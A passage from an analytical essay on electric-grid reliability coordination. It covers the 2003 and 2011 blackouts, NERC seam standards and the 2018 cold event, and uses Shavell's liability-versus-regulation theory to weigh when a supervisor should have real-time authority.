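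NERC's policy gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to make the system secure again. FirstEnergy had software that could find the problem, but its operators did not routinely use it and did not know that the line had failed. Even if they had started promptly, they might not have finished in time, because the Hanna–Juniper line also hit a tree at 15:32, three or four minutes before the deadline.

The power from Hanna–Juniper moved to the remaining lines, and the load on Star–South Canton rose from 82 to 120 per cent of its normal rating but stayed below its emergency limit. At 15:36 MISO called FirstEnergy to warn that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause an overload. The line had already been down for four minutes, but neither party knew this when the call began.

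The Star–South Canton line tripped at 15:41:35 and stayed out of service. Lower-voltage lines around Akron, which were not designed to carry so much power, had begun to sag and fail two minutes earlier. Sixteen of them had tripped by about 16:09, and customers using about 600 megawatts lost power.

### Why loading relief could not work

AEP's operators saw the overload on Star–South Canton and at 15:35 asked PJM for transmission loading relief. Under this procedure, a coordinator cuts scheduled power sales whose power flows partly over an overloaded line. It first cuts the sales with the weakest claim to use the lines, then reduces the others in proportion. A shared program, the Interchange Distribution Calculator, estimates how much of each sale flows over a given line.

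The procedure was too slow because cuts usually took effect 30 to 60 minutes after the coordinator issued them. If PJM had issued cuts as soon as AEP called, the earliest relief would have come at 16:05. The Star–South Canton line tripped six minutes after the call, and Sammis–Star tripped at 16:05:57.

It would also have achieved little. If, for example, 5 per cent of a sale's power flows over a line, cancelling 1,000 megawatts of that sale takes only 50 megawatts off the line. The 350 megawatts of relief AEP wanted would then mean cancelling 7,000 megawatts of sales. When investigators ran the calculator for that hour, they found that scheduled sales across Ohio barely affected the overloaded lines. Most of the power on Star–South Canton was going to local customers. Some of it replaced the output of Eastlake 5, including 342 megawatts that FirstEnergy had bought from PJM and 126 from the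 utility Ameren. The Task Force concluded that only significant load shedding around Cleveland could have relieved the line.

Under NERC's existing policies, loading relief was for preventing an unsafe condition. Once a line was actually overloaded, operators were supposed to change generation, switch lines or cut off customers at once. Level 6, the highest level of the loading relief procedure, provided for such action, but AEP's operator asked for level 3. Using loading relief for actual overloads was a widespread habit. MISO had spent part of the same day doing so in Indiana, and the conclusions of NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* criticised coordinators and utilities for relying on it when they needed emergency action.

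Operators understandably preferred loading relief, which spread the cost over many traders by a formula, while cutting off part of Cleveland would have required one person to give an order. AEP and PJM also both knew how to use loading relief, and no one had written the procedure they needed.

### Calls across the boundary

The size of the request puzzled PJM's operator, who wanted an explanation before acting on it. Most requests were for 25 to 50 megawatts, and this one grew from about 240 to 350 during the call. He also had to ask AEP what a blue highlight on his screen meant, and the estimated flows he was looking at lagged behind the raw readings AEP could see. While they talked, Star–South Canton tripped, and the AEP operator watched other lines open one after another.

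The PJM operator eventually decided to call MISO because "they're going to have to talk to FE". AEP's knowledge thus had to pass through two coordinators to reach FE, whose lines were failing. The Task Force puts the call at 15:48, and NERC puts it at 15:55.

On that call, PJM reported the loss of Star–South Canton and MISO reported the loss of Hanna–Juniper. Neither had known of the loss the other reported. PJM did not pass on what AEP had said about the smaller lines. They then compared figures for Sammis–Star, the main remaining route into the area from the southeast. PJM had 1,378 from AEP, while MISO read 1,109 and then 1,199, and they wondered whether Star–South Canton had come back into service. The MISO operator said that there was too much going on to investigate. They ended the call without discussing what anyone should do, and NERC wrote of an "eerie lack of urgency".

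NERC found that the two coordinators had no effective procedure for handling a violation that one saw in the other's area. Its policy required them to have one but did not specify what it should contain. Each operator passed on some of what he knew but left the next step to someone else.

At 15:56 PJM called FirstEnergy directly to say that Sammis–Star was over its emergency limit. FirstEnergy could not confirm this, partly because it was using a different limit. It rated the line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a unit that counts reactive as well as ordinary power, while MISO, PJM and AEP all used an emergency rating of 1,076. FirstEnergy owned the line and was responsible for its rating, but it had not told all the others of the change. Their models agreed on the line's route and that it was in service, but differed on when it was overloaded. A flow of 1,200 would have been 112 per cent of the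 limit for MISO, PJM and AEP, and 92 per cent for FirstEnergy.

The danger would soon have been apparent under either rating, because the Sammis–Star line was carrying 130 per cent of the higher one just before it tripped.

FirstEnergy was receiving other warnings. Its operators heard from the Perry nuclear plant three times, and at 15:46 Perry's operator said the unit would not last much longer. A tree-trimming crew saw the Hanna–Juniper line strike a tree but reported the fault on the wrong line, which the control room could see was still carrying power. At 15:42 one operator told the computer staff that something was seriously wrong with the system, but control room staff shared such clues poorly. After PJM's call, FirstEnergy's staff still thought AEP was the one losing equipment.

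### What MISO could have ordered

FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that gave MISO control over its members' lines, and MISO's tariff did not cover FirstEnergy. The Task Force found that MISO therefore lacked the authority that NERC's policy required a coordinator to have. It also found that MISO should still have directed FirstEnergy to return its system to a safe condition before the cascade began.

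The two findings are compatible. NERC's policies were voluntary, but they gave coordinators the responsibility to act in an emergency, including by cutting off customers. FirstEnergy already had a duty under the same policies to restore N-1 security within 30 minutes, so a directive from MISO would have told it to do what it was supposed to be doing. FirstEnergy might have challenged MISO's right to insist, but to do so it would have had to examine its own grid.

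MISO gave no orders that afternoon, so its authority over FirstEnergy was never tested. Its operators saw their job mainly as managing congestion and helping when asked, and MISO had delegated much of its oversight to its members. NERC concluded that MISO did not provide a second check on its region. The doubtful contract probably contributed to this limited view of its role, but lack of information was the more immediate obstacle that day, because MISO could not order a remedy for a problem it had not seen.

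By contrast, MISO had a working contingency analysis for the last 24 minutes, from 15:41. By the end of its call with PJM, it knew that two major lines were down and a third was apparently overloaded, but it still issued no directive. NERC later required MISO to re-examine its agreements with its members and verify that it could direct them in an emergency, including to shed load. NERC also required PJM to improve its communications with neighbouring coordinators, and the Task Force wanted MISO and PJM to hold joint drills.

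### How much load, and by when

Investigators simulated what would have happened if FirstEnergy had cut off customers in the Cleveland–Akron area. They judged the results partly by the voltage at the Star substation, where the lowest acceptable level was 95 per cent of normal.

| Time of the cut | Size | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15:41 | 500 MW | Star voltage rises from 91.7% to 95.6%; Star–South Canton falls from 91% to 87% of its emergency rating (Task Force) |
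| Before 15:41 | 1,000 MW | Star voltage reaches 96.6%; Star–South Canton falls to 81% (Task Force) |
| After Star–South Canton trips at 15:41 | 2,000 MW | Could have halted the failures in northeastern Ohio (NERC) |
| After a substation failure in Akron at 15:59 | 2,500 MW | Could have halted the failures in northeastern Ohio (NERC) |
| Before 16:05:57 | 1,500 MW | Star voltage rises from 90.8% to 95.9%; Sammis–Star falls from 120% to 101% of its rating (Task Force) |

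The early cuts might not have saved Star–South Canton, because a tree had already grown into its path. According to the modelling, though, they would have kept Sammis–Star in service later. The Task Force treated the loss of that line as the point where a local failure became regional.

The estimates for the later cuts differ, apparently because the investigators were asking different questions. The Task Force's 1,500 megawatts was just enough to save the Sammis–Star line, which would still have been at 101 per cent of its rating. NERC's larger figures were for halting the failures across northeastern Ohio, and an operator would have been wise to use them. Even 2,500 megawatts is about a fifth of what FirstEnergy's customers were using at the time, and about 4 per cent of what the blackout eventually interrupted.

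FirstEnergy could not have cut even 1,500 megawatts of load quickly. Its operators could disconnect few circuits by remote control, and its load-shedding plan relied on sending staff out to switch off groups of customers in turn. That method suits a shortage of power, which usually builds over hours. NERC ordered the company to develop the ability to cut 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes of a directive from MISO or FirstEnergy's own operators.

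With that ability, FirstEnergy would have had enough time. If MISO had taken five minutes to study the results it obtained at 15:41 and one minute to give the order, FirstEnergy would have finished the cuts by 15:57, about nine minutes before Sammis–Star tripped. With the tools it actually had, FirstEnergy would probably have needed to start much earlier, when the case for cutting anyone off was weaker. No line was above its normal rating between 15:05 and 15:32. NERC found that FirstEnergy also lacked the spare generation to fix the problem within half an hour, so a fully informed MISO might have had to order power cuts on an ordinary August afternoon with every line within its limits.

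The grid was insecure for one hour and 16 seconds before the Sammis–Star line tripped. After that, no one could stop the cascade. The relay that disconnected the line had reacted to heavy load and low voltage as it would to a short circuit, and similar relays did the same on other lines as the power shifted. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

### How much was the coordinators' fault

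NERC counted a failure as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it. FirstEnergy's lack of awareness of its own grid's condition met this standard, as did its failure to control the trees near its lines and the coordinators' failure to provide effective help. But NERC also called FirstEnergy's failures the "principal causes" and those of MISO and PJM "contributing factors". By the time of the Task Force's report, NERC had identified seven violations of its policies: four by FirstEnergy, two by MISO and one by MISO and PJM together.

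The ranking seems right, although it fits poorly with a test under which every cause is equally necessary. If FirstEnergy had kept its lines clear of trees, this blackout would almost certainly not have happened. NERC judged it extremely unlikely that those three lines would fail at random within about half an hour in calm weather. The system would still have been fragile, since the loss of the Perry plant that afternoon could have caused a voltage collapse.

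Better coordination might not have prevented the blackout. NERC argued that working software would have let MISO warn FirstEnergy in time for both to act. But FirstEnergy had already dismissed two calls from AEP about a line the two companies shared, and it did not act on MISO's call at 15:36 or PJM's at 15:56. It might not have acted on another warning either. MISO would probably have needed to order FirstEnergy to act, and FirstEnergy would have needed a quick way to carry out the order.

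That doesn't excuse the coordinators. A utility can't be relied on to notice that it has lost its alarms, and the industry had created coordinators so that someone else would. MISO failed to do so mainly because of an outdated line status and a switch that an analyst forgot to turn back on. PJM could see, through AEP, that the trouble was spreading, but it considered it MISO's job to raise the problem with FirstEnergy. The coordinators' failures removed the best remaining chance of confining the blackout to northern Ohio, which FirstEnergy's failures had put at risk.

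## Seams after 2003 and the rules for working across them

On 14 August 2003, MISO and PJM each knew of a lost line that the other had not heard about, and they ended their call without agreeing who should act. NERC and the coordinators have since tried to close such gaps with binding standards and contracts between neighbouring coordinators.

Some of the standards respond to the failures of that day. According to FERC's 2026 summary, IRO-018-1 requires a coordinator to have a monitor that warns its operators when the alarm system has failed. A companion standard gives transmission operators the same duty, so a utility should no longer lose its alarms without noticing, as FirstEnergy did. Coordinators must also exchange information on planned and unplanned outages, which should keep them from relying on a database that owners had a day to update.

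### When coordinators disagree

The main rule for seams is NERC's IRO-014-3, *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators*. FERC approved it in November 2015 and still listed it as mandatory in its 2026 filing. It replaced three older standards, according to NERC's 2015 petition.

Under IRO-014-3, coordinators must have procedures for notifying one another, handling shortages, controlling voltage, exchanging outage data and holding regular calls. They must review the procedures at least every 15 months, and every coordinator that would have to act under a procedure must agree to it in writing. A coordinator that identifies or expects an emergency in its own area must notify the other affected coordinators.

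If coordinators disagree about whether there is an emergency, the affected coordinators must operate as though there is one. The coordinator that identified the emergency in its area writes an action plan, and the others must carry it out unless doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. NERC rates any breach of these duties as severe.

Suppose three equal lines bring 1,200 megawatts into a city, two of them in coordinator A's area and one in B's. Storm damage has cut the emergency limit of each of A's lines to 550 megawatts, but B's model still shows 700. If B's line failed, A's lines would carry 600 megawatts each, so A sees an emergency that B does not. A plans to cut imports to 1,100 megawatts by raising generation in the city and lowering it at a power station in B's area. B must order that station to reduce output, even though its own model shows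 no problem. Acting on a false alarm would waste only the extra cost of generating in the city, while ignoring a real emergency could black the city out.

The rule thus favours the more worried coordinator, which is sensible when precautions cause little disruption, but it makes no exception for those that cause a lot. If A's plan required B to cut off 100 megawatts of its own customers, B would have to do so even if it believed A's calculation was wrong.

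Coordinator A's plan binds coordinator B, but A can't give orders to the power station in B's area, because utilities have to obey only their own coordinator. The plan therefore has to go through B's control room, which takes time.

The text also leaves two cases unclear. The first is a disagreement about the remedy. An older standard, IRO-016-1, required coordinators that could not agree on a solution to adopt the more conservative one. IRO-014-3 requires a coordinator to follow another's plan when they disagree about whether the emergency exists. Under a literal reading, B would have more freedom to reject A's plan if it admitted that there was an emergency than if it denied it, which NERC is very unlikely to have intended.

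The other unclear case is an emergency that a coordinator sees in its neighbour's area, as PJM did with the Sammis–Star line in 2003. Both coordinators would now have to act as though the emergency existed, but the coordinator responsible for writing the plan is one that identifies an emergency in its own area. PJM could have invoked the rule more easily for Star–South Canton, because one end of that line was in its territory.

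### Contracts between neighbours

The standards cover all seams in general terms, so neighbouring coordinators set the details for their own seam in joint operating agreements. MISO and PJM signed theirs at the end of 2003, and FERC accepted it the next year. It covers the exchange of data and models and identifies the lines that both operators' power flows affect.

Since 2005 MISO and PJM have also shared the work of relieving overloaded lines that they both use. Suppose a line in MISO's area needs 20 megawatts of relief. MISO's cheapest remedy costs $200 an hour for each megawatt taken off the line, but a power station in PJM's area can do it for $50. PJM changes its generation, and the relief costs $1,000 an hour instead of $4,000. Afterwards, PJM pays MISO if PJM was using more than its agreed share of the line's capacity, and MISO pays PJM if PJM was using less. Because these rules are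 set in advance, the control rooms don't have to negotiate payment while a line is overloaded.

In December 2013 Entergy's companies joined MISO and extended its territory to the Gulf of Mexico. A single 500,000-volt line joins the new southern region to the rest of MISO, while 193 lines of various voltages join MISO to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), its neighbour to the west. Much of the power MISO sends from north to south therefore flows through its neighbours' networks. MISO and SPP had a long dispute over how much of this flow their agreement allowed.

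They settled, along with several other affected utilities, and FERC accepted the settlement in January 2016. MISO may send up to 3,000 megawatts south, with a firm right to 1,000 and use of the other 2,000 only when capacity is available. This limit is contractual, not the lines' physical capacity, according to FERC and NERC's *The South Central United States Cold Weather Bulk Electric System Event* (2019).

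### The cold morning of 17 January 2018

The settlement's first severe test came two years later, when unusual cold reached the Gulf states. MISO, SPP, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and Southern Company each coordinated part of the affected area. About 14,000 megawatts of generation failed between 15 January and the morning peak on 17 January. With earlier outages, more than 30,000 of the area's roughly 118,000 megawatts were unavailable.

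By 2 am on 17 January, conditions on the lines were causing concern. MISO declared an energy emergency in its southern region, where demand peaked at 31,852 megawatts. The flow from north to south passed the 3,000-megawatt limit and reached 4,331 megawatts at about 6:30. The settlement envisaged that MISO would bring the flow back under the limit within 30 minutes, but it did not. To keep to the limit, MISO would have had to find another 1,331 megawatts in the south or cut off about 4 per cent of the region's demand.

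Instead, MISO told the other three coordinators that it would exceed the limit, and that it would act if its flows caused an emergency on their systems. None of them declared one, although all had heavily loaded lines. They switched lines and cut scheduled power sales to reduce the strain. MISO also bought 700 megawatts of emergency power from Southern Company, 300 from TVA and 150 from a Georgia operator, according to T&D World. Conditions eased after 8 am, and no coordinator had to order load shedding.

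FERC and NERC judged the operators' actions effective and timely, but the margin was small. If the south had lost its largest exposed source of generation, 1,163 megawatts, MISO would probably have had to cut power to customers to restore both voltage and reserves.

The coordinators responded better than they had prepared. Before the winter, MISO had calculated that 4,650 megawatts could safely flow south. That morning its neighbours met constraints with the flow at or below 3,000 megawatts, so the agreed limit was a poor guide to what the grid could carry. MISO's study had scaled generation up and down without modelling the loss of particular power stations. None of the four coordinators had expected all their areas to be constrained at once.

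The coordinators adopted a new procedure in December 2018. MISO must now keep the measured flow within the limit, whereas the earlier requirement covered only the flow planned by its dispatch software. MISO must also send its neighbours forecasts for the next five days. The procedure sets out the order of steps for relieving overloaded lines.

FERC and NERC also wanted to require a neighbour to declare an emergency before MISO cut off customers to reduce the flow. MISO would then not black out homes to meet a contractual limit when nobody else was in danger, but a neighbour in trouble would have to say so quickly.

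The event did not test the disagreement rule, because the coordinators did not dispute one another's accounts. They also had several hours to talk.

### One coordinator for the West

Western utilities had tried a more radical remedy by removing the seams between coordinators altogether. Three coordinators covered the Western Interconnection until the end of 2008. Utilities worried about problems at the boundaries and wanted a coordinator that was not run by a grid or market operator, according to the Western Interstate Energy Board's *Anticipating and Preparing for Multiple Reliability Coordinators in the Western Interconnection* (2018), a paper for state regulators. On 1 January 2009, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) became the coordinator for the whole Interconnection. Its offices in Washington state and Colorado could each monitor the entire area, and it had a single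 detailed model of the western grid.

Less than three years later, on the hot afternoon of 8 September 2011, a blackout spread across southern California, Arizona and Baja California in Mexico in 11 minutes. It cut off about 2.7 million customers, who had been using about 7,800 megawatts, according to FERC and NERC (2012). San Diego lost power completely, and some customers waited 12 hours to get it back.

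At 15:27:39 a 500,000-volt line tripped in Arizona after a technician skipped two steps while switching equipment. Power bound for San Diego moved to other routes, and some of it overloaded two transformers in the Imperial Irrigation District, a smaller utility in the California desert. Both transformers tripped within 40 seconds of the line. A third tripped at 15:32, and the district lost hundreds of megawatts of customer load.

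More and more of San Diego's supply was coming over five lines from the north, past the San Onofre nuclear plant. An automatic scheme there would disconnect all five if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps. The scheme disconnected them at about 15:38, and the rest of the region lost power within 30 seconds.

The seams that mattered were between utilities under the same coordinator. The Imperial Irrigation District could see only one or two points beyond its own network and did not know at the time that the Arizona line had tripped. Its neighbours did not know that it had lost its transformers. A federal power agency had been without contingency analysis since 13:59. WECC's software showed problems on the agency's system, but the agency never told WECC that it had lost its own tools, so WECC did not know that it needed to pass on the warnings.

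WECC could see both the lost line and the lost transformers, but issued no orders. When its operator called the line's owner, Arizona Public Service, the utility told him the line would be back within minutes. That was wrong, because the voltages at its two ends had moved too far out of step for it to reconnect. WECC had four operators on shift for an Interconnection with 37 balancing authorities and 53 transmission operators. As alarms sounded and utilities telephoned, the operator responsible for studies had to stop that work to help answer calls.

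An order to start power stations would have come too late, since even the fastest turbines needed about ten minutes to reach full output. Cutting off customers around San Diego might have worked. The current on the five northern lines was about 5,900 amps after the first trip and 6,700 just before the third transformer failed, so WECC had several minutes to keep it below 8,000. But WECC had no way of knowing that this order was needed, because it did not know the San Onofre scheme existed.

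A second automatic scheme disconnected a line and shut down more than 400 megawatts of generation that San Diego was relying on. In the inquiry's simulation, if the scheme had disconnected only the line, the five northern lines would have stayed in service and only the Imperial Irrigation District would have lost power. Nobody had studied how the two schemes would interact.

The inquiry focused mainly on what operators could have done before the first line tripped. The Imperial Irrigation District's software had shown 44 minutes earlier that losing one transformer would overload the next, but its operator did not have the display open. Generating more power inside the district at that point might have prevented the cascade. The inquiry made 27 recommendations, and in July 2012 NERC's president wrote to WECC about eight wider concerns, according to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*.

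### The end of the single coordinator

FERC and NERC investigators found that WECC, as coordinator, had violated nine requirements of five standards. In 2015 WECC agreed to a $16 million penalty, $13 million of which was offset by improvements beyond what the standards required. It added 18 operators. The coordinator became a legally separate company, Peak Reliability, in 2014. Until then, WECC had both enforced the standards in the West and run a coordinator bound by them, although it kept separate staff for the two roles.

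Peak depended on funding from the utilities it served, and staff accounted for about 72 per cent of its 2018 budget. In September 2017, a group of utilities in the Rocky Mountains announced plans to join SPP, which would also become their coordinator. In December, Peak said it was exploring a western electricity market with a subsidiary of PJM. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs California's market, responded in January 2018 by announcing that it would leave Peak and become a coordinator itself. It offered the service to other utilities for less than Peak charged, and many accepted.

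Peak announced in mid-2018 that it would close. CAISO took over its own area in July 2019, BC Hydro became the coordinator for British Columbia in September, and CAISO took over most of the remaining utilities in November. SPP took over its share in December, when Peak stopped work. Alberta already had its own coordinator. The break-up seems to have had more to do with cost and rivalry between markets than with any finding that a single coordinator was a mistake.

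The Western Interstate Energy Board listed five risks in 2018, while the change was still being planned. The table compares them with the current rules.

| Subject | Risk foreseen in 2018 | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Coordinators would not agree on what counts as an IROL | A common framework has governed ordinary limits since 2024, but methods for IROLs still differ |
| Shared model | Nobody would maintain the western model, which used more than 169,000 measurements | Western coordinators must maintain a common reference model |
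| Planned outages | The standard on outages covered only each coordinator's own area | Procedures under IRO-014-3 must cover the exchange of outage information |
| Protection schemes | Many of the West's 250 or more automatic schemes would cross the new boundaries | Coordinators must agree on how to choose which schemes to include in their studies |
| Oscillations | Swings in power between distant areas could arise in normal conditions and cross several coordinators' areas | The common modelling method must take them into account |

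The rules on the model, protection schemes and oscillations come from western requirements that NERC and WECC proposed in 2019 and that are now part of IRO-002-7. Each coordinator derives its own live model from the common reference, and the rules do not require them to share one. The Western Interstate Energy Board had warned that coordinators might switch off their view of areas outside their responsibility.

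The Board was also sceptical of certification, the process by which a new coordinator shows that it meets NERC's standards. It considered certification a bare minimum and pointed out that certification had not prevented the 2011 blackout.

In the five years after Peak closed, the Western Interconnection had no cascade on the scale of 2011. This is weak evidence that the new arrangement is safe. The previous cascade of that kind was in 1996. At a rate of about one such event every 15 years, there would be a 72 per cent chance of five years without one even if nothing had improved.

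### One coordinator or several

A single coordinator has no neighbours within its Interconnection to disagree with. Four coordinators form up to six pairs, and the Eastern Interconnection's 12 form up to 66, though many of those pairs don't share a boundary. Each seam needs its own procedures, data links and drills. A single coordinator can also run one study of the whole Interconnection and rehearse restarting all of it after a blackout.

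Having a single coordinator also creates a single point of failure. WECC's two offices protected against a fire or a broken data link, but not against an error in the model they shared. In 2011, that model gave the Imperial Irrigation District's transformers half the impedance that WECC's planning model did, which changed their calculated loading by about 16 per cent. A second coordinator with its own model might have noticed the error. It might also have caused confusion, as in 2003, when operators argued over flows and ratings while lines were failing.

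Operators who cover a smaller area can know it better because they have fewer utilities to call and fewer protection schemes to remember. WECC's operators, who had the whole West to watch, had no reason to think about the event that the San Onofre scheme protected against until it happened. More staff can make up for some of this, but they cost money, and Peak's customers left for a cheaper service.

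Independence is an argument for the single coordinator that the West gave up. Peak had no market of its own when it began, while CAISO and SPP both run markets and compete for the same utilities. A coordinator whose customers can leave may be slower to give them expensive orders. Nothing in the record shows that this has happened, but it is hard to detect through rules of conduct.

The events of 2003, 2011 and 2018 don't settle whether one coordinator is better than several. Two coordinators failed in 2003, one failed in 2011 and four succeeded in 2018, but the four had hours to act, while WECC had 11 minutes in 2011. The failures had common causes that a merger would not have fixed, including poor models, overloaded or badly informed staff and protection settings that nobody had studied together. Several coordinators can probably do as well as one in a slow event if they share a reference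 model and have agreed beforehand what each will do. In a fast event, a call between control rooms may take up all the available time, so they would have to rely on having operated the system safely beforehand, as a single coordinator would.

In Europe, command has stayed with the national grid operators. Under a 2019 European Union regulation, Regional Coordination Centres, which the national operators own, study the security of the grid across borders and calculate how much power can safely be traded. A national operator can decline their recommendations if it gives reasons. On some matters the centres can also issue "coordinated actions", which national operators must carry out unless doing so would breach their own security limits. The centres work mainly on the days and hours ahead. In real time, each national operator controls its own grid and calls its neighbours when it needs help,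 and no regional centre can order it to cut off customers.

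## Supervision before, during and after an event

Europe's regional centres and American coordinators differ partly in when they act. Before an event, a supervisor can set standards and refuse licences. During it, a supervisor can order people to act or to stop. Afterwards, a supervisor can investigate, impose penalties, make whoever caused the harm pay for it, and require a redesign. Grid supervisors do all of this, and what they do at one stage affects the others.

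### How each stage feeds the others

When a coordinator orders a power station to produce another 100 megawatts, it is usually acting on a limit that engineers set months earlier, and mandatory standards require the station to obey. Auditors can later listen to the recording of the call. If the order came too late, reviewers can change the procedure, as Louisiana's regulators asked MISO to do after the power cuts of May 2025. The inquiries into the 2003 and 2011 blackouts led to binding standards, monitors that detect failed alarms, and more operators on shift in the West.

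The stages can also weaken one another. The extra duties that come with an IROL discourage coordinators from setting one, and fear of blame afterwards can make operators slow to cut off customers. In the fast phase of a cascade, the outcome depends on how engineers set the relays beforehand, and the inquiry corrects those settings later.

### What decides the best time to act

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed the standard theory of when the law should step in. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper published the following year in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, compared safety rules with liability, which means making the injurer pay for harm after it happens. Four factors decide between them:

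- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether the injurer could pay for all the harm
- whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit
- what each method costs to administer

Liability works well when companies understand their own risks, have enough money to pay and expect victims to sue. Otherwise, the case for regulation is stronger.

The list does not include whether harm can be undone. Liability serves to compensate victims and deter injurers, and Shavell's analysis is mainly about deterrence, which can work even when harm is irreversible. If a patient at home dies because a blackout stops a ventilator, no payment can compensate the patient, but the prospect of a large enough payment could still deter the utility, provided a court can set the amount and the utility can pay it.

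In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a company spends *x* on safety, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants the company to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company that faces only liability minimises a smaller sum:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

A company spends too little on safety if it might escape a lawsuit or if its assets are worth less than the harm it could cause. A regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others.

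Suppose a company that spends *x* million dollars has a 1 in (1 + *x*) chance of causing an accident. An accident would do $4 million of harm at one company and $196 million at another. Victims sue after one accident in four, and both companies can pay.

| Method | Safer company spends | Riskier company spends | Total cost of safety and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $1 million | $13 million | $30 million |
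| Liability alone | nothing | $6 million | $38 million |
| Best single standard | $9 million | $9 million | $38 million |
| $1 million standard plus liability | $1 million | $6 million | $37 million |

Combining the standard with liability costs the least because the standard governs the safer company, while the fear of lawsuits leads the riskier one to go beyond it. The standard can also be much looser than it would have to be without liability. But if the companies had only $25 million each, liability would lead the riskier one to spend only $1.5 million, so the $9 million standard would be best and adding liability would make no difference.

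Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when enforcement occurs and who carries it out. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) develops the scheme. The law can prevent an act, as a fence around a reservoir prevents pollution. It can punish a dangerous act whether or not harm follows, as when an inspector fines a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can make the injurer pay after harm occurs.

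Penalties for a dangerous act can be much smaller than penalties for the harm it causes and still deter people. In Shavell's example, an act gives someone a benefit of 50 but has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty imposed only after harm deters that person only if he has assets of at least 500, since 10 per cent of 500 is 50. A penalty certain to follow the act deters anyone with assets of at least 50. NERC uses this method when it penalises a coordinator for missing an assessment on a day when nothing failed.

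A coordinator's order is a form of prevention, but it comes after something has already gone wrong. Shavell allows for this when he remarks that, in more detailed models, the law might stop someone from firing a gun because he has already brandished it. The closest legal equivalent is the injunction, a court order to stop a dangerous activity, which courts usually grant after earlier behaviour has suggested danger.

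Prevention also has to be affordable. Putting a police officer in every car would prevent bad driving but cost far too much. Real-time supervision of the grid is relatively cheap, like a fence, because it takes only a few coordinators and most of their data come from instruments that utilities need anyway.

### The case for acting only afterwards

Opponents of real-time authority can argue that operators usually understand their own systems better than a supervisor does, and that a supervisor giving orders during an event has little time to learn. In 2011, the Western coordinator did not know about the automatic scheme at San Onofre that was about to black out San Diego. After harm has happened, investigators can take months to establish the cause, and the harm is itself evidence of danger. In Shavell's example of an exposed live wire, authorities who don't know how likely anyone is to step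 on it can set a penalty more accurately after someone has been hurt.

Even when supervisors have no role during an event, a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to install its own alarms and off-switches, and to use them without waiting for an order.

An outside supervisor also has to deal with false alarms. Suppose that ten of 100,000 suspicious situations would lead to serious harm. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If halting an operation costs $50,000, acting on every alarm costs about $50 million, so each of the nine correct halts would have to prevent more than $5.6 million of harm on average to justify the expense. Shavell suggests that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge dangerous behaviour as well as actual accidents. He describes much of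 this argument as conjecture, but it is hard to dispute that courts would face more cases, since most dangerous behaviour does no harm.

Orders can also make it unclear who is responsible. After the Louisiana power cuts, Entergy could say it had followed MISO's order, while MISO's tariff did not provide for compensating the customers. If each utility had made its own decision, regulators could more easily have decided whom to hold accountable.

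These arguments are strongest when the people at risk have chosen to deal with the operator. A company that signs a contract can investigate the other party, ask for a deposit or go elsewhere, and it knows whom to sue.

### Where penalties fall short

Households in New York had no contract with the Ohio utility whose lines failed in 2003. Each household's loss was too small to justify a lawsuit, and tracing the losses to one company took a long official inquiry. When harm is spread across many outsiders, lawsuits are unlikely, so the threat of one is a weak deterrent.

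Losses can also be too large to recover. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. NERC had by then identified seven violations of its policies, which were voluntary. If the present maximum penalty of about $1.5 million had applied to each violation for one day, the total would have been about $10.5 million, or roughly a quarter of one per cent of the lower estimate.

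Penalties work by influencing choices, so they do little to prevent failures that nobody chose. FirstEnergy did not decide to run its control room without alarms, and its operators didn't know the alarms weren't working. Shavell similarly argues that the threat of punishment has little effect on people using an insecticide that only the authorities know is carcinogenic. He adds that the authorities could tell users about the danger, which would remove the need to step in early. By that reasoning, a coordinator that issued warnings and left decisions to the utilities might be enough.

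Experience on the grid suggests that warnings alone are not enough. FirstEnergy dismissed AEP's calls about a line the two companies shared. Even a utility that believes a warning may not want to cut off its own customers to protect someone else's. The power to give orders therefore matters most when a utility doubts the danger or would have to act against its own interests to protect others.

Real-time authority is useful only for dangers that rules written beforehand can't handle. A better argument for its opponents is that regulators could write strict standards, require insurance and punish breaches whether or not harm follows, which would deal with both uncompensated harm and unwilling companies without anyone giving orders during an event. On the grid, the dangers that such rules can't handle are mostly unforeseen combinations of outages, such as a dozen power stations out of service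 near New Orleans while a tornado-damaged line awaited repair. A rule strict enough to make every such combination safe would leave a great deal of equipment idle on ordinary days.

### When real-time authority is worth having

Taken together, the arguments on both sides give six premises, all of which should hold before anyone sets up a real-time authority:

1. Harm spreads between operators. If it stays with the operator who caused it, that operator has a good reason to stop it, and liability can deal with the rest.
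2. No operator sees the whole. An operator that could see the danger to everyone could act on it or warn the others.
3. Danger can be measured early. The supervisor needs a sign that reliably appears before the harm, such as the flow a line would carry after the next failure.
4. There is time to act. Someone must detect the danger, study it, give an order and carry it out before the harm spreads.
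5. The order reaches those who must obey. The supervisor has to know whom to contact, and the recipient needs both a duty to comply and the means to do so.
6. The coordinator does less harm than it prevents. Its harm includes false alarms, mistaken orders, and any damage from its own failure or misuse of its power.

The premise that no operator sees the whole system is the easiest of the six to do without. An operator could see a danger to its neighbours and ignore it because acting would be expensive. In that case, an order would still be useful.

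If one of those five fails, other kinds of supervision may still work. When there is no time to act, operators can rely on automatic devices and on limits set beforehand. If nobody can measure the danger early, standards and investigations are still available. If the people who need to act aren't bound by an order, legislators or regulators can extend the duty to obey to them, as NERC is trying to do with data centres.

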